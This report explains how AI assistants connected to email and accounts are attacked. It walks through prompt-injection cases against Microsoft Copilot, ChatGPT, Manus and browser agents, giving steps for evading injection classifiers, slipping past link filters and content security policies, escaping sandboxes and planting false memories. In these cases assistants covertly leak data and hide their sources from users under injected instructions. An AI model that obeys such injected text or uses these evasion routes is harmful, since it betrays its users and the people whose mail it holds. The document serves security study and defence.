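# AI assistants with access to email and accounts: security risks and the responsibilities of vendors

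## What an assistant connected to a mailbox can do, and why a message can steer it

An AI assistant is a product that uses a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a given text continues) to read a person's data and act for that person. Familiar examples are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. A plain chatbot can use only what the user types or pastes. An assistant with a connector, which links it to an outside account such as Gmail, OneDrive or a calendar, can also search old mail, draft and send replies, open attachments and move meetings. People usually call it an agent once it takes many such steps on its own.

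This access creates a security problem because anyone can send the user an email, and the language model that reads it cannot reliably distinguish a stranger's instructions from the user's. An outsider can therefore write a message that makes the assistant hand over private data.

Many people have already connected AI agents to their accounts. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), ordinary users began letting agents manage calendars, handle files and control browsers at the start of 2026. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a consumer survey from that year by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures on what people had given agents access to: email 36%, web browsers 33%, messaging apps 31%, cloud storage 29%, calendars 27%, health apps 23% and financial accounts 20%.

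The survey covered more than 5,000 US adults, according to *Yapay zekâ artık para da kazandırıyor*, a report in the Turkish business newspaper Dünya. TechRadar doesn't specify which group its percentages describe. The 36% figure probably refers to a narrower group than all adults, such as people who already use AI or agents, because Dünya reports that 25% of adults use AI daily.

Other surveys don't settle the question. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% of the 2,026 US adults polled by the fraud-prevention company SEON in October 2026 said they used an AI agent for a personal task at least weekly. That is hard to reconcile with Dünya's figure unless many respondents count an ordinary chatbot as an agent. In the SEON poll, only 34% would share calendar access and 32% would share nothing. Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks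 following security incidents* reports that consumers in another 2026 survey, by the identity company Ping Identity, were especially cautious about giving AI access to their money and email, although email tops Menlo's list of what people have shared with it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user wants an assistant to summarise their unread mail. The first two steps below happen once, when the user connects the mailbox, and the rest happen with every request.

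1. The user picks the Gmail connector in the assistant. The browser opens a page run by the account provider, here Google, which lists what the assistant is asking for. This list is the scope. Gmail has separate scopes for reading mail and for sending it, and the reading scope opens the whole mailbox, even if the user only ever wants summaries of today's messages.
2. The user clicks "allow", and the account provider issues an access token, a digital key that lets the assistant in without the password. Most providers use a standard called OAuth for this. The provider checks that the token is valid and that the scope permits the action. It has no view of why the assistant wants a particular email.
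3. The user types the request. The vendor's software places it in the model's context, the stretch of text the model works from, along with the vendor's standing instructions and a description of the available tools ("search mail", "read message", "send message").
4. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The vendor's software carries out the call with the access token and gets the unread messages back.
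5. The software adds the text of those messages to the context, beside the user's request. This can include text that a human reader would never notice, such as white letters on a white background.
6. The model continues from everything now in the context. It may write the summary, or it may produce another tool call, to open an attachment or send a reply, and the software carries that out too (some products ask the user to confirm first).

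Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports that OAuth grants, which give a tool access to an account, stay in place until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. The article draws on data from Nudge Security, which found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of the organisations it monitors and an OpenAI integration in 67%, with Google Workspace as the most common endpoint for both. These organisations are customers of a security firm, so others may differ.

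At work, an agent often runs on the credentials of the employee who built it and can reach whatever that employee can reach. The logs then show the employee's name, so an investigator may struggle to tell the employee's actions from the agent's.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and a careless program would paste it into its own command and run it. This attack is called SQL injection, and the programmer Simon Willison named "prompt injection" after it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. As Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a language model offers no such separation, because everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes.

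Vendors try to separate instructions from other text with role markers. The software wraps each piece of text in tags that label it as the vendor's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning, or the output of a tool. Developers then train the model to rank these sources, so that it obeys the user and treats tool output, such as a fetched email, only as information.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the markers do this job inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag itself. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' sentences inside tool-output tags, where a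 command in an email fetched by an assistant would appear. Across four models, the classifier still rated these sentences as 76 to 88% user text and never as more than 20% tool output, so the models had in effect identified the speaker by style rather than by tag.

The researchers then tested whether this confusion leads to leaks. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to send out a file. Some templates stated that the text came from the user, and others imitated the chat formatting of other models. The researchers hid the resulting texts in web pages, asked an agent to summarise the pages, and ran 1,000 attempts. The agent leaked the file 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least user-like, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most user-like. The wording of the command never changed, so the difference can't come from the model spotting a suspicious request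 in one case and missing it in another. The framing around the command did change, but the link between rating and leaks held even among templates that all labelled the text as coming from the user.

In a separate experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page while a file of secrets sat on its machine. The page contained a fake user command to upload the file. Five of the six models, all from OpenAI, followed the command 0 to 2% of the time, and the sixth did so 26% of the time. When the researchers added a forged passage in the style of the model's own private reasoning, explaining why the upload was fine, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70% on every model.

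Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks mostly because they have memorised what those attacks look like. The plain command's low success rates are consistent with this. An attacker who uses a stock phrase will therefore mostly fail against a well-trained model, even though a demonstration can make the attack look effortless. But sending email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can rephrase and try again.

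The classifier work covers only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the tests used web pages instead of email, and developers have since released stronger models than the GPT-5 generation used in the reasoning experiment. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for current products. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because web pages and emails reach the model by the same route.

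### Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking

This kind of attack, which hides instructions in content the assistant reads, is called an indirect prompt injection. It differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a chatbot out of its rules, for instance to get a recipe for napalm. Jailbreaking harms the vendor's reputation or third parties. In an indirect injection, the victim is the user, who has done nothing wrong.

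Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore injection, because they don't see an embarrassing chatbot answer as their problem. The boundary is not entirely clear in the research literature, where "direct" prompt injection often includes some of what users type to get round the rules. Indirect injection is the kind that matters when deciding who is responsible for a leaked mailbox.

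This also happens outside laboratories. In 2026, the password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. Among the developers, 47% reported that an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions buried in a webpage, document, email or tool output, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026). The figure includes accidents as well as attacks, and 1Password sells products that address the problem.

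### The three conditions for a leak

Injected instructions alone don't leak anything. According to Willison, theft becomes possible when an assistant has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker can write, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

An email assistant meets all three conditions by design. The mailbox holds private data, which the assistant must read to be useful. It also holds untrusted content, since anyone who knows or guesses the address can put text in it. An assistant that can send or forward mail can also pass private data to outsiders. Willison's example is an email that asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them.

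Many other accounts rely on the inbox for password resets, as Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity company Descope, points out in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*. An attacker who can make the assistant forward incoming mail could request a password reset from a shop or a bank and use the emailed link to take over the account. A second login step outside email would stop many such attempts.

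An assistant without permission to send mail may still leak data. If its answers can contain images or links, injected instructions can make the model write a web address that points to the attacker's server and has the stolen text added at the end. When the image loads or the user clicks the link, the server records the address, including the stolen text. Attacks that need no action from the victim beyond normal use are called zero-click, and those that need a single click on a link are called one-click. EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Willison (2025) discusses in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, used this kind of image address.

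A vendor can't remove access to private data, because a mail assistant needs it to work. Screening out unknown senders would help somewhat, but it would make the product worse, and attackers also write from hijacked accounts of people the victim knows. The remaining option is to block the ways data can leave the account. Willison reports that vendors fixed almost all the flaws of this type that he had collected by blocking one of these routes. This also makes the assistant less useful, because sending replies is a large part of what people want it for. It doesn't prevent harm inside the account either, since the assistant can still delete mail on a stranger's instructions.

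### The people and companies involved

An attack on a connected mailbox involves more parties than an ordinary hack. The attacker may need only the victim's email address. The user gave the assistant access to the mailbox. The vendor built the assistant, including the software around the model, and decided which tools the model gets. The account provider runs the mailbox, issued the token and defined the scopes. When someone connects ChatGPT to Gmail, OpenAI is the vendor and Google is the account provider. Microsoft is both when Copilot reads a Microsoft 365 mailbox. At work there is also a deployer, usually the employer, which chose the assistant for its staff and may control the assistant's settings.

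Then there are the people who wrote to the user. Their medical news, salary figures and complaints sit in the inbox too, and a leak exposes them along with its owner. Inside Retail's *Will privacy concerns hold back the rise of agentic commerce?* makes the same point about the calendars of colleagues and contacts, who never agreed to an agent's access. They typically have no contract with the vendor, and no way to know that an assistant is reading what they send. (European privacy law divides the organisations that handle such data into controllers, which decide how and why to use it, and processors, which handle it on their behalf.)

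People disagree about who should answer for an agent. In the SEON poll, 885 people answered a question about who should be responsible when an agent completes a fraudulent transaction. The company behind the agent was the choice of 65%, while 14% named themselves, 11% the merchant and 10% the bank or card provider. The security and engineering staff in 1Password's survey named various roles within the organisation, and 5% held the agent itself accountable.

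### How flaws get a number and a score

Nearly every account of these attacks mentions CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of software flaws. Each entry has an identifier made of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, so that researchers, vendors and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. The catalogue's organisers authorise large vendors, including Microsoft, to assign numbers to flaws in their own products. A CVE number shows that someone registered the flaw but isn't evidence that criminals ever used it.

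CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit (whether the attacker can work over the internet, needs an account, or needs the victim to do something) with the damage to the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. A zero-click flaw therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical one-click flaw.

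CVSS fits language models a bit awkwardly because its scale has no natural place for an attack that works one time in ten, as an injection may well do. A count of CVE entries is also likely to miss part of what researchers have found, because vendors can repair hosted assistants on their own servers, with nothing for the user to install, and some of these repairs never get a CVE number.

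## How one email or link made Microsoft's Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft's assistant in Outlook, Teams and its other office software, and Copilot Personal is a separate consumer version. Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers at three security companies published six attacks on one or the other, in enough detail to follow the data from the victim's account to the attacker's server. All six were demonstrations, and Microsoft has fixed the flaws. The researchers who found EchoLeak and ReLeak, the two attacks that begin with an email, knew of no customers who had lost data to them.

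### EchoLeak, from the email to the attacker's server

Aim Labs, the research group of the AI security firm Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Cato Networks later bought the firm, and the group is now Cato AI Labs. Its head, Ravia (2025), describes each step of the attack and the protection it had to get past in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot first searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's context. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but an outsider can add text to the material it searches by emailing an employee.

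The attack begins with a plain text email, which the attacker can send from any address. The email carries no malware, so an ordinary mail filter has little to detect. The employee doesn't need to open it. The attack works only when Copilot retrieves the email while answering a question, so the attacker wants it retrieved as often as possible.

Search systems of this kind usually convert each chunk of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the text at a point in an abstract space. They convert the question the same way and retrieve the chunks closest to it. A short email occupies one point, so the system retrieves it only for questions near its subject. Ravia's team therefore wrote a very long email that the system would cut into many chunks. Each part was disguised as guidance on a different workplace matter, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions.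 Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but does not say how often.

The team also considered a subtler method, in which an attacker could alter some characters in a message to scatter many versions of it across the embedding space. When they tried this kind of change with an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity score between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the score for two phrases on unrelated subjects. A language model can still read such a copy. The team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, and the simpler method worked anyway.

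Nothing at this stage stopped Copilot from using outside emails to answer internal questions. Ravia believes no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, which it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, without mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot.

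Ravia blames a shortage of training data, since injections can take any subject, tone or language. More data would probably help, but only to a point, because business email is full of requests to collect and send documents. A filter strict enough to stop every such request would also stop a lot of ordinary mail.

The email instructed its reader to pick out the most sensitive information in the context. By then the context held the employee's question, internal documents and the stranger's email, and the model applied the email's instructions to all of it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a privileged program that fetches protected files for a user who has no right to them. Copilot did not check at this point whether a message from outside the company should influence how it handled internal data.

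According to Ravia, an attacker could take the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched for the conversation, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is less than the whole mailbox, and the amount depends on what the employee had been asking about.

**Writing the address.** The email also told its reader to put the chosen information at the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and Microsoft had a filter to remove links to outside sites before the user saw them. The filter recognised the usual form of Markdown link, with the address directly beside the link text, but missed the form that puts the address on a separate line. This gap alone was enough for the attack to work whenever the employee clicked the link.

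The same gap in the filter let the model insert an image instead of a link, so the browser would request the attacker's address as soon as the answer appeared, without the user clicking anything.

Copilot's page also had a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load content. The policy had only about thirty entries for images, nearly all of them Microsoft's own services, so the browser refused to contact the attacker's server.

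The team then searched the allowed domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service had no such requirement. The browser requested an "image" from Teams, as the policy permitted, and the Teams server fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text. The policy controlled what the browser did, but not what Microsoft's servers did afterwards.

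Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, which might have led the employee to the attacker's email. In the email, the attacker asked the "recipient" not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it. The employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image.

### Which protection would have mattered

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, matches possible defences to these steps. According to its table, strict control of outgoing requests, such as a tighter content security policy or a proxy that fetches only approved images, is enough to stop the leak. Neither labelling outside text so that the model treats it differently nor keeping outside mail out of answers by default is listed as stopping it.

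Reddy and Gujral's prose is inconsistent with their table. In the prose, they write that hard separation of outside text could have blocked EchoLeak, and that the attack fails by design if mail from unknown senders never feeds answers about internal projects. They worked from public material and ran no experiments, so their work can't show which version is right. The prose is more convincing on keeping the mail out, since an email that never enters the context can't steer the assistant, but the weak effect of role tags in the experiments by Ye and colleagues makes the table more convincing on labels.

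Excluding outside mail prevents Copilot from answering many useful questions about messages from customers and suppliers. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's fixes included an option to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts, but this option protects only the customers who turn it on.

### Links that carry their own prompt

The data security company Varonis found three attacks that need one click but no email in the mailbox. All three use a feature of Copilot's web pages that let a link contain a question, much as a link to a search engine can contain a search term. When the page opened, Copilot ran the text in the link as a prompt. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection.

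Text from a link reaches the model as the user's own request, whereas the hostile text in EchoLeak arrived as retrieved material, which the model should have treated as information. Even a model that never confused requests with retrieved material would follow the link's text, because the software presents it as the user's words. The remedy is also simpler, at least in principle, because the page can show the text and wait for the user to submit it.

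The **Reprompt** attack affected Copilot Personal. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the Copilot chat history. BeyondMachines reports that the attack needed no plugins or connectors, so it threatened even people who had never linked an account to Copilot.

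The attack kept running after the user closed the chat. The link only started it, and further instructions came from the attacker's server. Inspecting the link would therefore not have revealed everything the attacker meant to take.

Varonis found **CoSnitch**, also in Copilot Personal, by repeatedly asking Copilot about itself. When Copilot declined a request, it usually explained why, and the researchers gradually worked out its protections from these explanations. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) calls this "meta-hacking". Eventually they learned enough to build a link that ran a prompt without further action by the victim.

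The damage depended on which accounts the victim had connected to Copilot. Without any, the researchers could reach only what the victim had shared with Copilot in their sessions. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that with Gmail, Drive and Calendar connected, the researchers could use the prompt to make Copilot collect passwords from emails, stored files and calendar events. Google's own systems had no flaw.

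One part of CoSnitch worked without the prepared link. Copilot remembers facts and preferences across conversations. The researchers built a web page that placed the attacker's instructions in that memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page. Varonis warns that the instructions would survive changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device. People usually take those steps after a break-in, but none of them clears the assistant's memory. The victim would have to know to check the memory and delete the entry.

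**SearchLeak** (CVE-2026-42824) used the technique against a workplace product, Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) writes that the Varonis team was surprised that prompts in links worked there too, because business products are supposed to have extra protections. The attack combined this weakness with two others.

One flaw was in the timing. Copilot displays its answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Once the answer was complete, Microsoft's protection wrapped it in a code block so that the browser would show any HTML (the language of web pages) as plain text. Until then, the browser rendered any HTML as part of the page. If the HTML contained an image, the browser requested it immediately, and the data was sent before the protection took effect.

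The other concerned Bing. Copilot's page had a content security policy, as in EchoLeak, and it allowed images from Bing. To search for pictures similar to one at a given web address, Bing's servers fetch that address. So the browser contacted Bing, and Bing fetched an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen text. This kind of flaw, called server-side request forgery, is more than a decade old. Bing was already on the list of allowed domains that Ravia published with EchoLeak in 2025.

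Taler's demonstration took the title of an email. Email titles often contain one-time login codes, and in Taler's example one appeared in the attacker's log. The prompt could also have Copilot search the calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive. The link pointed to a genuine microsoft.com address, so a cautious employee or a link filter would probably not have flagged it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Varonis presented a proof of concept and did not report any use by criminals.

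According to Taler, the chain needed all three parts. The link let the attacker put HTML into the answer, the timing flaw kept the code block from neutralising it, and Bing got the request past the policy. Microsoft could therefore stop SearchLeak by repairing any one of them, but the other two could still be used in a different chain.

### ChatMate and the two-way connection

An attacker who hides the stolen text in a web address must decide in advance what to ask for. In the ChatMate attack, Ori Lahav and colleagues at Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of the data security company Rubrik, removed this limit by making Copilot open a connection through which the attacker could send new requests and read the answers. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*, a Japanese report on a press briefing that Lahav gave in Tokyo in November 2026, describes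 the attack.

The attack started with a document that contained hidden instructions. The attacker needed a pretext to get the victim to upload it to Copilot, but people often ask assistants to summarise documents from strangers. The instructions made Copilot run code in a sandbox, a closed environment that should keep the code away from everything else.

The sandbox had no internet connection, but the computer it ran on, a node in a cluster managed by the Kubernetes software, did. A path traversal flaw in the Azure software that runs such sandboxes (CVE-2026-32193) let the code get out and use the node's connection. In a path traversal, a program accepts a file location that leads outside the folder it is supposed to stay in. Lahav's explanation was that the sandbox exposed more to attack than its purpose required.

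In a demonstration of about 35 seconds, the attacker asked the victim's Copilot for a transcript of every document containing passwords and a summary of private meetings, and it answered. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the uploaded document. An attacker with such a connection can read each answer before deciding what to ask next, which fixed instructions in an email don't allow.

### ReLeak, three exits from one email

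Cato AI Labs published ReLeak on 3 December 2026, about eighteen months after EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, it starts with an email from the attacker. The employee later asks Copilot something ordinary, and Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions. The employee doesn't open the message, click a link or approve an action. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft's XPIA protections again failed to stop the attacks. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, an Italian account, Copilot didn't carry out blunt commands but did carry out instructions that looked like legitimate requests. EchoLeak used essentially the same method in 2025.

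The researchers found three separate channels for the stolen data.

In CVE-2026-124115, Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image automatically through Bing, which fetched the attacker's address. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed at least one click. Cato began reporting its findings in late July 2026, after Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak, so the repair evidently left some way to send data out through Bing, though it may have closed the route Varonis used.

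Copilot can create files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint. In an attack using the vulnerability CVE-2026-124132, an email made Copilot create a file containing a link with confidential information in the address. A background service at Microsoft then processed the file and visited the link. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

In the tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Closing the chat would not have stopped the transfer, and neither would the strictest content security policy, because the employee's browser played no part in it.

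**Code in the sandbox** (CVE-2026-78501). Copilot ran Python code that sent confidential information directly to an outside server. The code ran in a sandbox called the code interpreter, and Microsoft promises in its documentation that this sandbox has no incoming or outgoing network traffic. The researchers got around the isolation some months after Microsoft had repaired the flaw behind ChatMate. Antipov notes that agents built with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaws affected them.

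Any one of the three channels was enough to leak data. An attacker could in theory combine them in case one failed, but Cato didn't demonstrate all three together.

An attacker's email also seems able to expose more data than it could in EchoLeak. Ravia described theft of data already in the conversation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the ReLeak email makes Copilot retrieve information, which can include emails, documents and financial data that the employee has permission to see. If so, the attacker no longer has to wait for the employee to ask about something valuable.

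### The six cases compared

All six cases meet Willison's three conditions for a leak. They differ mainly in how the attacker's text reaches the assistant and how the data get out.

| Case | Entry point | Data reachable | Channel | User action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email | Chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved for the conversation | Image address, fetched by a Teams server | An ordinary question to Copilot |
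| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | Link containing a prompt | Name, location and details from chat history | Requests to the attacker's server, continuing after the chat closed | One click |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Link containing a prompt; a web page could also plant instructions in memory | What the user had shared with Copilot, plus Gmail, Drive and Calendar if connected | Transfer to the attacker's server, started by the link | One click; for the memory attack, asking for a summary of the page |
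| SearchLeak (Copilot Enterprise Search) | Link containing a prompt | Emails, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Image address, fetched by Bing | One click |
| ChatMate (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Document | Documents and meetings open to the victim's Copilot | Two-way connection from an escaped sandbox | Uploading the document |
| ReLeak, image (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email | Anything the employee's permissions allow | Image address, fetched by Bing | An ordinary question to Copilot |
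| ReLeak, document (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email | Same | Link in a generated file, visited by a background service | An ordinary question to Copilot |
| ReLeak, sandbox (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email | Same | Direct transfer by code in the sandbox | An ordinary question to Copilot |

### Why new leaks kept appearing

Microsoft repaired each of these flaws, and the repairs seem to have worked on the routes they targeted. None of the later attacks reopened the Teams route from EchoLeak. But an email could still steer the model in 2026, as it had in 2025, and an attacker then needed only one open route to get data out. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

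Cato had a commercial reason to find the progress disappointing, because it sells protection against such attacks. Besides blocking ways for data to get out, Microsoft made changes, described by Reddy and Gujral, that strip certain links and images from incoming external content before the model reads it. A hostile email now has to look more innocent than before, which is some progress, even if Cato's team managed to write one.

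The leaks depended on web flaws as well as on a steerable model. Reprompt, CoSnitch and SearchLeak relied on a page that ran a prompt straight from a link. A web developer could have prevented that without improving the model, and the same is true of the Bing requests, the late code block and the path traversal. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had fixed Reprompt, so CoSnitch is not evidence that the fix failed.

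The growing number of ways for data to leave Copilot matters more than any single one. EchoLeak needed the employee's browser to load an image. By the time of ReLeak, Copilot could also write files and run code, and each of these abilities gave data another route to the internet. Microsoft had built its protections around the chat window, where they could inspect an answer before or while the browser displayed it, but a file that a background service opens minutes later doesn't pass through that window.

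Microsoft's policy treated its own domains, including those of Bing and Teams, as safe places to load images from. That is reasonable if the domains only serve images, but a large company runs many services that fetch outside addresses for legitimate reasons, and any of them on the allowed list can pass data to a stranger. Taler advises companies to review every allowed domain for this behaviour. The review is tedious but finite, and it would have caught both the Bing and Teams routes.

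New ways to make Copilot leak data are also getting easier to find. For ReLeak, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test messages, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Varonis worked out much of CoSnitch just by asking Copilot why it had refused. Attackers can use both methods, but so can Microsoft, which can also test before release, with access to its own filters and servers that outsiders lack.

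These cases don't show how often such an attack would succeed against an ordinary company. Researchers publish the attacks that work, not the unknown number that failed, and they can keep testing on their own accounts until something gets through. A criminal's email to a real employee must get past the filters, come up in a search and steer the model, and the criminal gets less feedback on what went wrong. But a criminal can email thousands of employees at once and needs only a few of the emails to work.

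## Other ways into connected accounts, and what attackers have used

In the Copilot attacks, hostile text steered the assistant, and the data then left through a web address or an internet connection. Researchers have also moved one user's mail into a stranger's ChatGPT session without sending it to an outside server, run code hidden in an email, and planted false memories that affected later conversations. Criminals have stolen access tokens, which let them into accounts without steering a model.

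### A shared clipboard inside ChatGPT

When a ChatGPT task requires running code, OpenAI's software starts a container, an isolated environment for that session. The containers have no direct internet access, and one account's container can't contact another's. Code often depends on software packages, though, so OpenAI let the containers download them from an internal store running on JFrog Artifactory. Containers from different accounts could all reach this store.

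Researchers at the security company Check Point discovered in June 2026 that the store could carry messages between accounts, according to CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026). Artifactory lets software label the files it holds with properties, each of which has a name and a value. A container needs only to read packages, but its credentials also let it change some of these properties, according to ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*. The researchers wrote a test value onto a stored file from one account and read it from another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that they split longer data across several properties and reassembled it at the other end.

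The attack then worked like this:

1. The attacker gets an instruction into the victim's ChatGPT session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: the victim pastes in a prompt from the attacker, opens a shared conversation that already contains the instruction, or uses a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured) with the instruction in its settings.
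2. From a separate account, the attacker writes a command into the properties of a file in the package store.
3. The victim sends an ordinary message. ChatGPT answers it and, because of the planted instruction, also fetches the command from the store.
4. ChatGPT carries out the command with whatever access the victim's session has. In the demonstration, it read mail from the victim's connected Gmail account.
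5. ChatGPT writes the result back into the store, and the attacker's session collects it.

The attacker didn't need a password, or a server to receive the data. A filter for suspicious web addresses would not have helped, because the attack didn't have to put the stolen mail in a web address. The planted instruction didn't need to specify what to steal, since the attacker could write that command separately.

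As ilSoftware.it points out, the attack did not let someone pick any ChatGPT account and read the Gmail connected to it. The victim first had to accept something the attacker had prepared. This requires more of the victim than receiving an email does, though people often share prompts and custom GPTs.

The only visible sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" label, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026). The label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, so an attentive user might have noticed the theft but could not have stopped it.

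OpenAI has since retired the package store, which was the second hidden route out of ChatGPT's containers that Check Point disclosed in 2026. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a path from the container to the public internet through which one malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files. Until outsiders have tried to get out of a vendor's code environment, these two routes and the two sandbox escapes at Microsoft are good reason to doubt the vendor's assurance that it is sealed.

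### Code hidden in an email to Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can connect to Gmail. Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, sent an email with a hidden prompt to a mailbox connected to it. Manus identified the prompt as malicious and told the user, but the researchers concluded from its response that it had begun to follow the instructions before a security mechanism interrupted it.

They therefore looked for instructions that the mechanism would recognise too late. According to TechRadar, they tried several approaches, including text in Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits, which the agent was to decode and run with Python. The approach that worked used JSFuck, a way of writing any JavaScript program with only a handful of punctuation marks. Manus apparently tried to decode the text and display it, and in doing so ran it as code on the server before the warning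 to the user appeared.

JSFuck probably worked because JSFuck text is already a working program, and the easiest way to find out what it does is to run it. Software can turn Base64 back into readable text without running anything, so it can check the result before any code runs.

The researchers ran only a harmless test statement, so they showed that an email could run code in Manus's environment, not that it could empty a mailbox. An older flaw suggests what an attacker could do with such access. *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes an injection that made Manus expose its own development server and then visit a website that recorded the server's address and password. Anyone with both could log in and control the machine, including any secrets and documents on it. The blogger reported the flaw to Manus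 in June 2025, and neither it nor Salt Labs' flaw still works.

### Browser assistants that are already logged in

An assistant built into a web browser can reach email without a connector, because it reads pages, fills in forms and clicks buttons in the user's own browser, where the user has usually already logged in. The account provider doesn't issue the assistant a separate token, and no scope limits it to reading.

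Zenity Labs, a research group at the AI security company Zenity, demonstrated attacks on five of these products at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to attack a victim who clicked nothing, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

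Claude in Chrome has a tool that runs JavaScript in the user's browser session. Zenity Labs' *Account Takeover via Claude in Chrome* explains how an indirect injection could trigger this tool without the user's knowledge and read any incoming Gmail message, including password resets. The researchers used those messages to take over the victim's other accounts. A user who had removed every connector would have been just as exposed if the browser was still logged in to Gmail.

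### False memories

Varonis' CoSnitch attack could plant instructions in Copilot's memory only if the user asked for a summary of a web page the attacker had prepared. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single email could do the same.

Suppose an email leads an assistant to save a note that a supplier has changed its bank account. The user deletes the email, and three weeks later asks the assistant to prepare a payment. The assistant takes the false account number from its own notes, which it trusts more than a stranger's message.

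Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no hint of this in its reply to the user, and later behaved differently because of it. They built a benchmark of 108 cases, covering false facts and false preferences in five categories of risk. Each case used a working email server and an inbox that mixed harmless messages with one from the attacker. They later asked the agent a question in a new session to test whether the planted memory had any effect.

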